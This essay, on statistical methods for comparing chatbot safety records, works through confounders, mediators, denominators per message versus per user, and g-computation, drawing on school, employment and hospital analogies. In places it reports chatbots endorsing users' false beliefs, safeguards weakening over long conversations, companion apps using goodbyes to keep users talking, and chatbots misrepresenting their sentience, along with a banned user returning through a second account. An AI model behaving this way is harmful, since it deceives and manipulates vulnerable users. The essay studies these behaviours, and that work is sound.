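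On some chatbot platforms, people talk to characters that other users have written. These characters are part of what a new user would meet, much as classmates are for a new pupil, so a parent should want their effect included. A regulator judging the developer's own model might prefer to hold the mix of characters equal. This adjustment is less clearly right than it is for schools, because the developer decides which characters to recommend and which to remove, whereas a head teacher can't choose the local unemployment rate.

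The officials' number, the Type B effect, sounds fairer to staff but is much harder to estimate. Estimating a Type A effect requires good measurements of each pupil's background and earlier attainment. Estimating a Type B effect also requires separating practice from context, and the two are probably correlated. If good teachers gather in prosperous schools, adjusting for prosperity also removes some of the effect of good teaching. Measuring practice directly would help, but most studies of school effects don't. They assume instead that schools in different contexts get their practices at random, which Raudenbush and Willms call implausible. Such studies can often give only an upper and a lower bound on how much Type B effects vary between schools.

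A regulator trying to isolate a developer's conduct will probably have the same problem. If careful developers attract careful users, adjusting for users' habits will give the users some of the credit that belongs to the developers. The regulator may learn more about conduct by inspecting the filters and design documents than by adding another covariate.

### Cause and responsibility

The phrase "factors the developer controls" covers two tests. One is whether the product changes the variable, which is a factual question, though often hard to answer. The other is whether the developer is responsible for the variable, which is a judgement about duties that can't be made from data alone. The two tests usually, but not always, give the same answer.

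| | Developer answerable | Developer not answerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Product changes it** | Conversation length, when notifications keep people talking | Users' willingness to confide, when a court has ordered the developer to keep deleted chats |
| **Product does not change it** | Users' ages, when the developer advertised to teenagers | Distress on arrival, when a charity sent people in crisis to the product |

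The top-left and bottom-right cells are the two chatbot stories from the start. Both are easy cases because the comparison should adjust for distress but not for length, whoever is asking.

The answers in the other two cells depend on who is asking. Using a chatbot doesn't change anyone's age, so the father needs to adjust for age however the product was advertised. If the regulator made the same adjustment, it would excuse harm that followed from the developer's choice of audience. Suppose the court order makes users confide less, so the chatbot misses warning signs and more people come to harm. The father's daughter would be using the product under that order, so the harm belongs in his comparison. A regulator might think it unfair to blame the developer for that harm, but it seems better to report the total effect and take the court order into account when setting the penalty, where it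 is easier to argue openly about responsibility. Holding candour equal would estimate a direct effect instead, and candour may be a collider, since lonely people may be more willing to confide whichever product they use.

### Tainted variables in discrimination cases

American courts have argued for decades about whether to adjust for factors that the defendant influenced. In a typical pay case, the employees' expert runs a regression of salary on sex and on legitimate factors such as education and experience. The employer then argues that the expert should also have adjusted for job rank. But the employer awards rank, and if it promotes women less often than equally good men, women may earn less as a group even though they earn the same as men of the same rank. Adjusting for rank will then make the pay gap disappear.

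Lawyers call such a variable tainted. Hersch and Bullock (2014), in *The Use and Misuse of Econometric Evidence in Employment Discrimination Cases*, quote a 1991 decision setting out the strict rule of the federal appeals court in Washington. Under that rule, the analysis must leave out a variable unless clear evidence shows that it rests on neutral, objective factors, applied consistently. For example, the analysis must omit rank if nobody knows whether promotions were fair.

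In *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, kept academic rank in the regression. Women doctors on the faculty of Yeshiva's medical school had sued over their pay from 1974 to 1979. The university wanted to include rank as a measure of productivity that counts of publications and years of experience would miss. The women replied that rank might reflect discrimination because it captured such intangible judgements. The trial judge found that promotions had followed merit. The women had dropped their claim of discrimination in promotions before the trial, so the appeals court let the finding stand and ordered that any new regression include rank. The contrast with Washington is smaller than it looks, because the Second Circuit also expected Yeshiva to show that any other variable it proposed was not affected by discrimination.

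The AI case is simpler than the employment case. An employer decides every employee's rank, but rank mediates the effect of sex on pay only if sex influences promotion, so courts have to ask whether the employer discriminated. In a comparison of products, the exposure is the product. If a layout change prolongs conversations, it is a cause of any harm that results from the longer conversations, even if the designers meant no harm and had no reason to expect any. An analyst can therefore show that a variable is a mediator without showing that the developer did anything wrong.

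Courts have also had to decide who must prove that a missing variable matters. The Second Circuit held that a court should discount a regression for omitting a variable only if the defendant shows that the variable affects salary and is correlated with sex. Hersch and Bullock think judges often require much less. In more than 63% of the 78 federal cases since 2000 that they collected, the court noted a complaint about missing variables. In a case against the retailer Sears, the court gave less weight to the employees' side partly because their regressions did not measure applicants' assertiveness, friendliness and physical appearance, but it did not require Sears to show that any of these differed between men and women.

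The Second Circuit's standard would suit comparisons of AI safety records. A developer that attributes a high incident rate to more vulnerable users should show that those users were more vulnerable than its rival's before they started using its product, and that this kind of vulnerability leads to harm. The developer may well be right, given how much the hostility of first messages varied across 24 models. But it is reasonable to ask the developer for evidence, because it usually holds the best evidence.

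Tainted variables can still be informative. Hersch and Bullock cite Ananda and Gilmartin's argument that including them helps a court find which decisions produced a disparity. If a pay gap vanishes after adjustment for rank, the court should examine promotions. Similarly, an engineer could adjust for conversation length to see whether it accounts for a gap between two systems' safety records.

### A procedure for sorting variables

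With the question settled, the analyst can put each candidate variable through the same steps.

1. **Fix the reference time.** For the father's question, this is the moment a person first uses the product.
2. **Ask whether the variable already had its value by then.** If it didn't, the product may have changed it.
3. **Ask what causes it.** Look for earlier influence by the developer, and for causes shared with harm.
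4. **Ask what it causes.** Adjust if it affects both the choice of product and harm. If it affects only harm, adjusting is optional, and if it affects only the choice of product, it is better to leave it out.
5. **Ask who records it.** Lin and colleagues warn that differences in logging and reporting can create apparent differences in performance, as the two unequal distress classifiers did.

We need to ask what caused a variable because it can pass the timing test even if the defendant caused it. Yeshiva University gave most of its faculty roughly equal percentage raises. The women who sued said that those hired before 1972, when the law against sex discrimination in employment began to cover universities, had started on unfairly low salaries, so equal raises kept them permanently behind. Someone who adjusted for salary in 1972 would see only the fair raises and miss the earlier gap. The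 Second Circuit ordered a new trial because the Supreme Court had since held, in *Bazemore v. Friday*, that an employer breaks the law if it carries earlier discrimination into the period the law covers.

Returning users pose the same problem for chatbots. One remedy is to compare only people who are new to both products, but the result then applies only to new users, who may differ from people who have stayed for years.

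The next table applies the procedure to the father's question. "Mixed" marks a mixed variable, like the palliative care code in the hospital case. A jailbreak attempt tries to get a chatbot to break its own rules. The treatments are reasoned defaults, and facts about a particular pair of products could justify changing them.

| Variable | Has its value at first use? | Main causes | Usual source of the record | Role and default treatment |
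|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | Date of birth | Sign-up form or age classifier | Confounder: adjust |
| First language | Yes | Upbringing | Device settings | Confounder: adjust |
| Past use of other chatbots | Yes | User's habits | Survey | Confounder: adjust |
| Distress before first use | Yes | Health, life events | Usually none | Confounder: adjust if measured |
| Task in first message | Mostly | User's need; suggested prompts | Classifier | **Mixed:** adjust, but check the prompts |
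| Distress voiced later | No | Earlier distress; product's replies | Classifier | **Mixed:** report with and without |
| Conversation length | No | User's need; product's design | Logs | **Mixed:** leave out |
| Jailbreak attempts | No | User's intent; earlier refusals | Classifier | **Mixed:** split into parts |
| Refusals | No | User's requests; model and filters | Classifier | **Mixed:** leave out |
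| Paid subscription | No | User's income; prices and free limits | Billing records | **Mixed:** leave out |
| Emotional dependence | No | Loneliness; product's design | Usually none | **Mixed:** leave out |
| Memory of past chats | No | Developer's design; user's settings | Logs | Part of the product: leave out |
| User's report of an incident | No | Harm; ease of reporting | Developer | Collider: do not adjust or select |

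Several mixed variables can be replaced by an earlier variable that captures some of the confounding but not the developer's choices. For example, a product may refuse often because it receives many dangerous requests, which is a fair point in its favour. But adjusting for the number of refusals would also remove the benefit of a filter that works. Adjusting for the task in the first message accounts for some of the difference in requests without removing the filter's effect. For the same reason, income before sign-up is a better variable than a paid subscription, which some people buy because the free version cut them off mid-conversation.

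A default can fail for a variable like language, which seems as fixed as age. If a product works badly in Swahili, some Swahili speakers will write to it in English, so the language of their messages depends partly on the product. The language setting on a user's phone probably doesn't depend on the product.

### Vulnerability that appears only in the conversation

Distress is the hardest variable in that table to handle. It may well be the most important confounder for serious harm, but developers seldom measure it before first use. They have only the conversation, which is partly the product's own output.

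The best large-scale data on this come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads people to false beliefs or that people hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors": the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, dependence on it and tendency to treat it as an authority.

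Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for distorting someone's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, which Sharma and colleagues consider a likely underestimate, since people often don't return to report what happened. Moderate or severe potential of any kind varied greatly by subject:

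| Subject of conversation | Share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Below 1% |

These figures give an idea of how far case mix alone could separate two products. If both had exactly these rates, with software rounded up to 1%, but one handled 80% software and 20% relationship conversations and the other the reverse, their overall rates would be 2.4% and 6.6%. A comparison that ignored the subject would make one look nearly three times as bad as the other.

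Disempowerment potential also rose clearly with each level of user vulnerability. But the vulnerability rating is a poor candidate for adjustment, because Opus rated vulnerability and disempowerment from the same transcript, which includes Claude's replies. In most of the groups of conversations with potential for distorting reality, the problem escalated as the conversation went on, with users building on beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Someone who arrives mildly worried about a neighbour and leaves convinced of a conspiracy may be rated severely vulnerable, and adjusting for that rating would leave the product's part in the deterioration out of the comparison. Attachment and dependence are even worse candidates, because a product can create them in users who had neither.

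Sharma and colleagues don't claim that vulnerability causes disempowerment, and they acknowledge other limits. Their data cover a single provider. They analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person from one to the next. The classifiers also make mistakes. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one step of a human's, but a one-step error can turn a moderate rating into a severe one. The screening removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the rates exclude them. Sharma and colleagues expect rates at other companies to differ both because models behave differently and because they attract different people. They have published their prompts so that others can make the comparison, but using the same prompts won't show how much of a difference in rates comes from the model and how much from its users.

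Their attempt to explain a trend shows the difficulty in practice. Ordinary conversations are deleted too soon to study changes over a long period, so they sampled more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. A change in case mix could have explained this, since high-risk subjects had also become more common. But the rates rose within those subjects too, so the change in subjects can't fully explain the increase.

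Vulnerability rose over the same period, but the cause is unclear. People's lives might have become harder, though Sharma and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain a steady trend. Users might have grown more comfortable disclosing their troubles, or the people who leave ratings might have changed. If the raters changed, adjusting the trend for vulnerability would be right. If people disclose more because newer models respond more warmly, the adjustment might remove an effect of the models. The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues decline to attribute it to any single cause.

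### Confounders measured too late

Epidemiologists often have a confounder that was measured only after the exposure, and the textbook advice is not to adjust for it. Groenwold, Palmer and Tilling (2021), in *To adjust or not to adjust?*, worked out when that advice is wrong. In their model, an unmeasured factor affects the exposure, the outcome and a later variable, which the exposure also affects. For chatbots, the unmeasured factor could be a user's distress on arrival, and the later variable the distress they voice in conversation. Adjusting for the later variable removes some of the confounding, because that variable carries information about the unmeasured factor. It also removes the part of the effect that runs through the later variable and can add collider bias. Generally, neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted estimate is right, so the analyst has to judge which is less wrong.

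In the numerical example, a one-unit rise in the exposure raises the later variable by 0.4, and each unit of that variable raises the outcome by 0.7. The exposure affects the outcome only through this variable, so the true total effect is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. With moderate confounding, the unadjusted estimate is 0.42, which is 0.14 too high. Adjusting for the later variable lowers the estimate to 0.03, which is 0.25 too low. The textbook advice not to adjust is therefore better here, though not by a wide margin.

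The advice fails in Groenwold and colleagues' example on neuroticism and the risk of death. People rated their own health when they joined the study, by which time neuroticism could already have affected their answers. But Groenwold and colleagues assume that a poor rating doesn't cause death and only reflects true health. With values they consider realistic, the bias is 0.08 without adjusting for the rating and −0.03 with the adjustment. Adjusting works better because the rating carries information about the confounder, and none of neuroticism's effect on death passes through the rating.

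Adjusting for distress in a chat log will probably help if the distress only reveals a state that existed before the user came to the product, but will probably make the comparison worse if the distress is a step by which the product leads people to harm. An invented example with both kinds of distress shows the trade-off. Products A and B have 100,000 users each. By the time a classifier reads the conversations, 10,000 of A's users and 20,000 of B's are in distress. On either product, 1% of distressed users and 0.1% of the others come to harm, which makes 190 people on A and 280 on B. The unadjusted comparison counts all 90 extra cases against B, while the adjusted comparison finds no difference.

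| Share of B's 10,000 extra distressed users whose distress B caused | Extra cases B really causes | Unadjusted estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| One fifth | 18 | 90 | 0 |
| Half | 45 | 90 | 0 |
| Four fifths | 72 | 90 | 0 |
| All | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Adjusting for distress gives the smaller error below one half, and leaving it out gives the smaller error above. The truth always lies between the two estimates in this example, but it can lie outside them in other cases, so reporting both as a range isn't always safe. Suppose B attracts sturdier people, so that only 5,000 arrive in distress, but then causes distress in 10,000 more. Now 235 of B's users are harmed, 45 more than among A's users, and the adjusted difference is still zero. B causes 90 cases, so both estimates are too low.

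An analyst who cannot measure the key quantities can try many plausible values. Groenwold and colleagues illustrate this with a study of blood sugar and blood pressure in which researchers had measured body mass index two months after blood sugar. Adjusting for the late measurement gave less bias than not adjusting in 82.7% of 100,000 combinations of assumed effects. That percentage depends on the ranges chosen for the effects, so it isn't the probability that adjusting is right. In another of their examples, on literacy among primary-school pupils, not adjusting was better. Their formulas also assume straight-line relationships and no interactions, conditions that rare yes-or-no harms won't satisfy exactly. For chatbots, the most important range is for how much distress each product causes, which few people have measured.

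Measuring distress earlier would be better than any of this. A classifier could read only the first message of a user's first conversation, or the developer could ask new users a few questions before the chatbot says anything. Neither method would identify everyone in distress. Anthropic's summaries of severe vulnerability describe conversations that ran from 15 to more than 300 exchanges, and people in the worst trouble may not mention it in their first message.

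## Conversation length and the choice of denominator

The default is not to adjust for conversation length, because it is assumed to be a mediator. This assumption holds only if a product's design changes how long people talk and longer conversations do more harm. There is evidence for both, but much of it concerns how models reply, not what happens to people afterwards. Length also enters many comparisons through the denominator.

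### Safeguards in long conversations

Longer conversations would be riskier even if a chatbot's safeguards never weakened. If one reply in 100,000 is dangerous, someone who receives 50 replies has about two and a half times the risk of someone who receives 20. Safeguards that weaken during a conversation increase the risk further.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) notes that Anthropic has also reported difficulty keeping a model safe over a whole conversation.

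Newer models seem to do better in long conversations. For *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI built a set of long conversations from realistic scenarios, choosing ones likely to make a model fail. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a further gain in long conversations where the danger becomes clear only gradually. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates for these two figures, so they don't show how often the model still fails.

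Outside researchers have found similar problems. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) compared deliberately hostile conversations of 11 and 101 turns, and found that a safe first reply did not reliably predict how a model would behave later. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) studied health conversations in which the user only kept raising other possible explanations, yet the model became less committed to its first answer and worse at recognising a correct one. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language increased over repeated exchanges, but that intervening during the conversation could reduce it.

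None of these tests counted people who came to harm, and the effect of length may be modest, as it was in the audit of mental-health conversations. But the tests suggest that the effect differs between models and that developers can change it. An analyst who estimates one effect of length for all products and subtracts it from each would therefore overcorrect some and undercorrect others.

### Designs that keep people talking

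The best evidence that design affects use comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral, professional voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

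People who used text spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 5.56 minutes for the neutral voice group and 6.16 for the engaging voice group. The two voice versions differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, so changing those instructions raised use by about 11%. The comparison with text is less reliable, because the researchers had to estimate how long people spent typing and reading.

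Half a minute a day is a small effect, but the participants were paid volunteers who had to meet a daily minimum. The heaviest users are more informative. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, the most common condition among the top tenth of participants by time spent was the engaging voice with no set topic.

Commercial products may go further to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that many users, especially the more engaged ones, type a goodbye before they leave, and studied how companion apps use that moment to keep them talking. These apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their revenue depends on engagement.

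*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations were twice as long when the chatbot professed romantic or strong platonic affection, or misrepresented its own sentience or abilities. This is weaker evidence, both because the sample was unrepresentative and because a longer conversation contains more replies in which such a claim could appear. The claims would therefore be correlated with length even if they had no effect on it.

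A design can also shorten use. ChatGPT, for example, suggests a break during very long sessions.

### Dividing by messages

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer redesigns its chatbot and the same million people keep using it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per user | 20 | 50 |
| People harmed | 200 | 400 |
| People harmed per million users | 200 | 400 |
| People harmed per million messages | 10 | 8 |

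The redesign has doubled the number of people harmed, but the rate per message has fallen by a fifth. Both rates are correct, and a simple identity connects them:

*harm per user = messages per user × harm per message*

The redesign multiplied messages per user by 2.5 and harm per message by 0.8, so harm per user doubled. A developer that publishes only harm per message leaves out the factor that got worse, messages per user.

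Analysts often model incident counts with Poisson regression, which predicts the logarithm of the expected count. Dividing by messages is equivalent to adding the logarithm of the number of messages to that model and fixing its coefficient at 1. This assumes that 2.5 times as many messages should bring 2.5 times as much harm, and that the product isn't responsible for the extra messages. Under these assumptions, the redesigned chatbot would be expected to harm 500 people, so any number from 201 to 499 would look like an improvement even though more people were harmed than before.

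Messages are a reasonable denominator when something outside the product fixes their number. An insurer with two million letters to summarise will send two million requests whichever model it buys, so it can compare errors per request. A parent wants a rate per person, but an engineer comparing the quality of individual replies may want a rate per message, as long as the replies answer similar requests.

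Even when harm is counted per person, the choice of denominator matters. Many companies count the users who are active in a given week, and a product can affect who is active. Suppose that on both A and B, one active user in 100,000 comes to harm each week. If people typically use A for 4 weeks and B for 26, then over six months about 4 in every 100,000 people who started using A will be harmed, compared with about 26 in every 100,000 who started using B. The weekly rates are identical because they adjust for how long each product keeps people using it.

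The denominator that adjusts for the least is the number of people who started using each product, counted at the reference time. The analyst follows all of them for the same period, including those who stop using the product.

Another problem is that conversations and messages aren't the same unit on every product. One app may open a new conversation at each visit while another keeps a single thread going for a year. Fang and colleagues measured minutes instead of messages because people may ask a text chatbot several questions in one message but ask a voice chatbot one at a time.

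### Infections per catheter-day

Hospitals have faced this choice of denominator when measuring infections from urinary catheters, the tubes that drain a patient's bladder. The usual measure is infections per catheter-day, one of the rates that CMS exempts from its rule about what was present at the start of care. But removing catheters sooner, one of the main ways to prevent these infections, also reduces the denominator.

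Wright, Kharasch and colleagues (2011), in *Reporting Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections*, measured infections both ways before and after a group of American hospitals tried to use fewer catheters.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter-days per patient-day | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Infections per 10,000 patient-days | 28.2 | 23.2 |
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 7.79 | 8.28 |

Infections per patient-day fell by 18%, while the standard measure, infections per catheter-day, rose by 6%. The rise could easily have been due to chance, so it doesn't show that staff were handling catheters less carefully. But someone who saw only the standard measure would have concluded that the programme had achieved nothing. Nursing units that cut catheter use more tended to have larger increases in the standard rate.

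This is probably because staff first remove catheters from the patients who need them least. The patients who keep theirs are sicker, so each remaining catheter-day is riskier. The same could happen if a chatbot suggested breaks and most people took them. The remaining long conversations would come mainly from people in trouble, and harm per message could go up while harm per person went down.

The Hospitalist (2012), a magazine for hospital doctors, quoted a specialist who recommended patient-days for improvement work, and warned that the standard rate could unfairly punish the hospitals doing most to remove catheters. 3M Health Information Systems' *Meaningful outcomes comparison requires risk adjustment* criticises the equivalent rate for central lines (tubes into a large vein) and notes that such measures help determine billions of dollars in hospital payments. Yet catheter-days remain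 standard, and Cal Hospital Compare (2026) still lists them as the denominator in its guidance.

The old measure has some merit. A hospital that treats many spinal injuries will need more catheters than its neighbours however good its staff are, and a rate per patient-day would make it look worse for that reason. Catheter use, like conversation length, is a mixed variable. Adjusting directly for spinal injuries, which patients arrive with, would be better than dividing by something the staff decide. Publishing all three rows of the table also helps, because readers can then see whether a hospital changed how often it used catheters or how safely.

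### OpenAI's figures per user and per message

In a post in October 2025, OpenAI published both per-user and per-message rates, which developers rarely do. It estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three problems in a given week and what share of messages contain such signs.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
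| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The figures count signs in users, not harms, and they don't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress, eased it or had no effect. Some people appear in more than one row. The suicide row also uses a broader definition for messages than for users. For users, OpenAI counted explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, but for messages it counted explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Dividing one figure by the other would therefore not be meaningful.

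The two remaining rows have more consistent definitions. The share of users is seven times the share of messages for psychosis or mania, and five times for emotional attachment. These multiples are rough because a reported 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015% before rounding. The share of messages is lower because most messages, even from people in a crisis, contain no such sign.

A share of messages therefore depends heavily on how many ordinary messages users also send. A rival could have the same share of users showing signs of psychosis, each sending the same number of worrying messages, but have users who send twice as many messages overall because the product is good at homework. It would report 0.005% of messages instead of 0.01%, and the problem would look half as common. Anyone comparing the two companies would need each one's average number of messages per user, which OpenAI's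 post doesn't give.

Detection adds more uncertainty. OpenAI says that its system must accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and that small differences in measurement can noticeably change such low figures.

### When distress and length affect each other

Design is only one cause of long conversations. Distress probably makes people talk for longer, and the chatbot's replies then ease or worsen it. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from real conversations, describes feedback loops in which chatbots amplify early signs of vulnerability.

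The father choosing a chatbot for his daughter can ignore this loop. If the users were similar when they started, he needs only the number harmed on each product. But a regulator considering a rule that would make both products end conversations early may want to know whether B would still harm more people than A. Answering that requires holding length fixed, which ordinary regression cannot do correctly.

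In an invented example, products A and B each have 100,000 users, all similar at the start. Halfway through their conversations, 10% of A's users and 30% of B's are distressed, because B's replies upset people more. On both products, 20% of calm users and 80% of distressed users then continue the conversation.

| Product and state halfway | Stop early | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A, calm | 72,000 | 18,000 |
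| A, distressed | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| B, calm | 56,000 | 14,000 |
| B, distressed | 6,000 | 24,000 |

Users who stop early have a 0.1% chance of harm if they are calm and a 1% chance if they are distressed. Continuing the conversation doubles the risk for both groups. Applying these same chances to both products gives 288 people harmed on A and 624 on B.

Comparing only the short conversations gives rates of 124 per 100,000 on A and 187 on B, a difference of 63. This comparison leaves out most distressed people because they didn't stop early. Only 2.7% of the people in A's short conversations were distressed, compared with 10% of all A's users. Under the regulator's rule, everyone would stop early, including distressed people.

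The analyst might then add distress to the regression, since it affects both length and harm. The difference between A and B becomes zero, because equally distressed people who stop at the same point have the same risk on either product. The adjustment hides the fact that B caused more of the distress. Distress halfway through the conversation is a confounder for the effect of length and a mediator for the effect of the product, so a single regression is wrong whether or not it includes distress.

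G-computation, a method from epidemiology, avoids the problem by splitting the calculation into two steps.

1. **Estimate how many users of each product become distressed.** Here that is 10% on A and 30% on B.
2. **Estimate the risk at the chosen length for calm and distressed users separately, then average the two using the shares from step 1.** For A this gives 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%. For B it gives 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% = 0.37%.

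If everyone stopped early, 190 people would be harmed on A and 370 on B. The rule would prevent 98 cases on A and 254 on B, but B would still harm 180 more people. As a formula, with *p* for the product, *l* for the length and *d* for the user's state halfway:

*risk(p, l) = sum over d of P(d given p) × P(harm given p, d and l)*

The first probability is measured before people decide whether to continue. The comparison of short conversations was flawed because it used the mix of people who had already chosen to stop.

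A real conversation has many more than two stages. The analyst would model how distress changes at each stage, given everything before it, and then simulate whole conversations under the proposed rule. Errors in the early models carry through to the later ones.

The method also depends on assumptions that may not hold for chat logs. It requires a good measure of distress and data on anything else that both prolongs conversations and leads to harm, such as loneliness. It also requires enough distressed people who stopped early. In the example, A had 2,000 of them, of whom 20 were harmed. If harm were a hundred times rarer, probably none of the 2,000 would have been harmed, and the estimate would depend entirely on the statistical model. The calculation also assumes that a short conversation under the rule would be like a short conversation now, but people who are cut off may open a new chat.

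### How the chatbot trial adjusted for time

Fang and colleagues assigned the versions of ChatGPT at random, so they could have compared the groups without adjusting for time spent. Their main regressions still adjust for daily time, along with age, gender and each person's earlier score. With time held equal, people who used either voice version ended the trial less lonely, less emotionally dependent on the chatbot and with less problematic use than people who used text. People who spent more time with any version did worse on all these measures and socialised less.

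The researchers' data show that voice increased time spent, so time spent is a mediator. It may also be a collider. The estimates that adjust for it are therefore not total effects, and may not be sound direct effects either.

Fang and colleagues don't report the same regressions without time. OpenAI's companion paper plots the average change in each group without that adjustment, but its regressions also hold time equal. A rough calculation from the published numbers gives an idea of what would change. In a linear regression, leaving time out adds the following to the estimated effect of voice:

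*effect of time on the outcome × extra time that voice users spend*

In the paper's statistical comparison, the engaging voice group spent 1.87 more minutes a day than the text group. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 minutes, so the gap is roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The next table compares the engaging voice with text. Negative numbers are better for voice, except for socialising, where positive numbers are.

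| Outcome and scale | Published estimate, time held equal | Rough estimate without adjusting for time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.034 | −0.01 |
| Socialising (0–5) | +0.030 | −0.01 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.114 | −0.04 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.041 | −0.01 |

Without adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, about two thirds of the engaging voice's advantage in loneliness, dependence and problematic use disappears, and its small advantage in socialising becomes a small disadvantage. This suggests that much of voice's apparent benefit came from comparing people with equal usage, although voice itself increased usage. The estimates are rough and all close to zero, so they don't show that voice is harmful.

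Besides time, Fang and colleagues measured dependence and problematic use too late. They took the "initial" values of both at the end of the first week, although they recorded loneliness and socialising before the trial began. If a version of the chatbot made people dependent within days, adjusting for the first-week value would remove part of the effect. They also excluded people who averaged fewer than ten messages per session, which restricts the comparison by conversation length. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained in the analysis.

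The published estimates for voice are also less certain than they look. The regression table lists 981 participants but about 4,900 degrees of freedom, roughly five per person. This suggests that the analysis treated each person's repeated measurements as coming from different people, which overstates precision. In a separate model that allowed for repeated measurements, neither voice differed significantly from text on any of the four outcomes, although that model also adjusted for time.

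The researchers could settle much of this with the data they already have. They would compare the groups as randomised, leave time and the first-week scores out of the model, and include everyone whose outcome they know, however little that person used the chatbot.

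## Jailbreak attempts

A jailbreak attempt is an effort to get a model to break its safety rules. Developers reasonably object to comparisons that ignore how many attempts each product faces, since a product shouldn't look worse just because more people attack it. The usual remedy is to divide successful attempts by all attempts. Like dividing by messages, this is an adjustment, and it treats the number of attempts as determined by users.

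The number of jailbreak attempts on a product is a mixed variable, because the developer controls only some of what determines it. Some people will want help with fraud or weapons whatever any developer does. But how often they try a particular product also depends on whether its developer bans them, whether it checks who they are, whether the product has a reputation for weakness, and how easily someone can try again after a refusal. Dividing by the number of attempts adjusts fairly for malicious demand, but it also gives the developer no credit for the attempts its enforcement prevented.

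### Why people attack one product and not another

Developers publish more about misuse in general than about jailbreaks, so most of the evidence is indirect, but it does show that demand for misuse exists independently of any one product. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort employed at least hundreds of staff, so one refusal was unlikely to end it.

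Bans may change what people attempt, though the example here is a single operation. In October 2024 OpenAI exposed "Stop News", a covert influence operation from Russia that made unusually heavy use of AI-generated images. When the operators came back, they mostly wanted text and seldom asked for images, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A French government agency had also noticed a steep fall in the operation's AI images after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. This looks like deterrence, but some of the demand may have moved elsewhere, because the operators had also begun using other companies' tools to make videos.

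Counts of bans are harder to interpret, because a high count can mean many attackers, strict enforcement or a broad definition of a breach. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and an August update (Anthropic, 2025) reported 690,000 for the following six months. The count was 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It is unlikely that attackers became eight times as numerous in half a year. The 2026 page counts breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries, while the 2025 pages mention only the usage policy. Someone banned for living in the wrong country may never have attempted a jailbreak. Mistaken bans may also have increased, since the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% in the first half of 2025 to 11% a year later.

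A ban also achieves little if the person can easily return. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which is about rival laboratories training their models on Claude's answers rather than about jailbreaks, describes resellers who replaced each banned account with a new one. A single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Individuals also return. O'Leary (2026), a vice president of OpenAI, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had banned an account in June 2025 whose owner later carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. OpenAI's system for finding repeat violators missed the killer's second account, which the company discovered only after police named the killer, as AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports. OpenAI has promised stronger detection.

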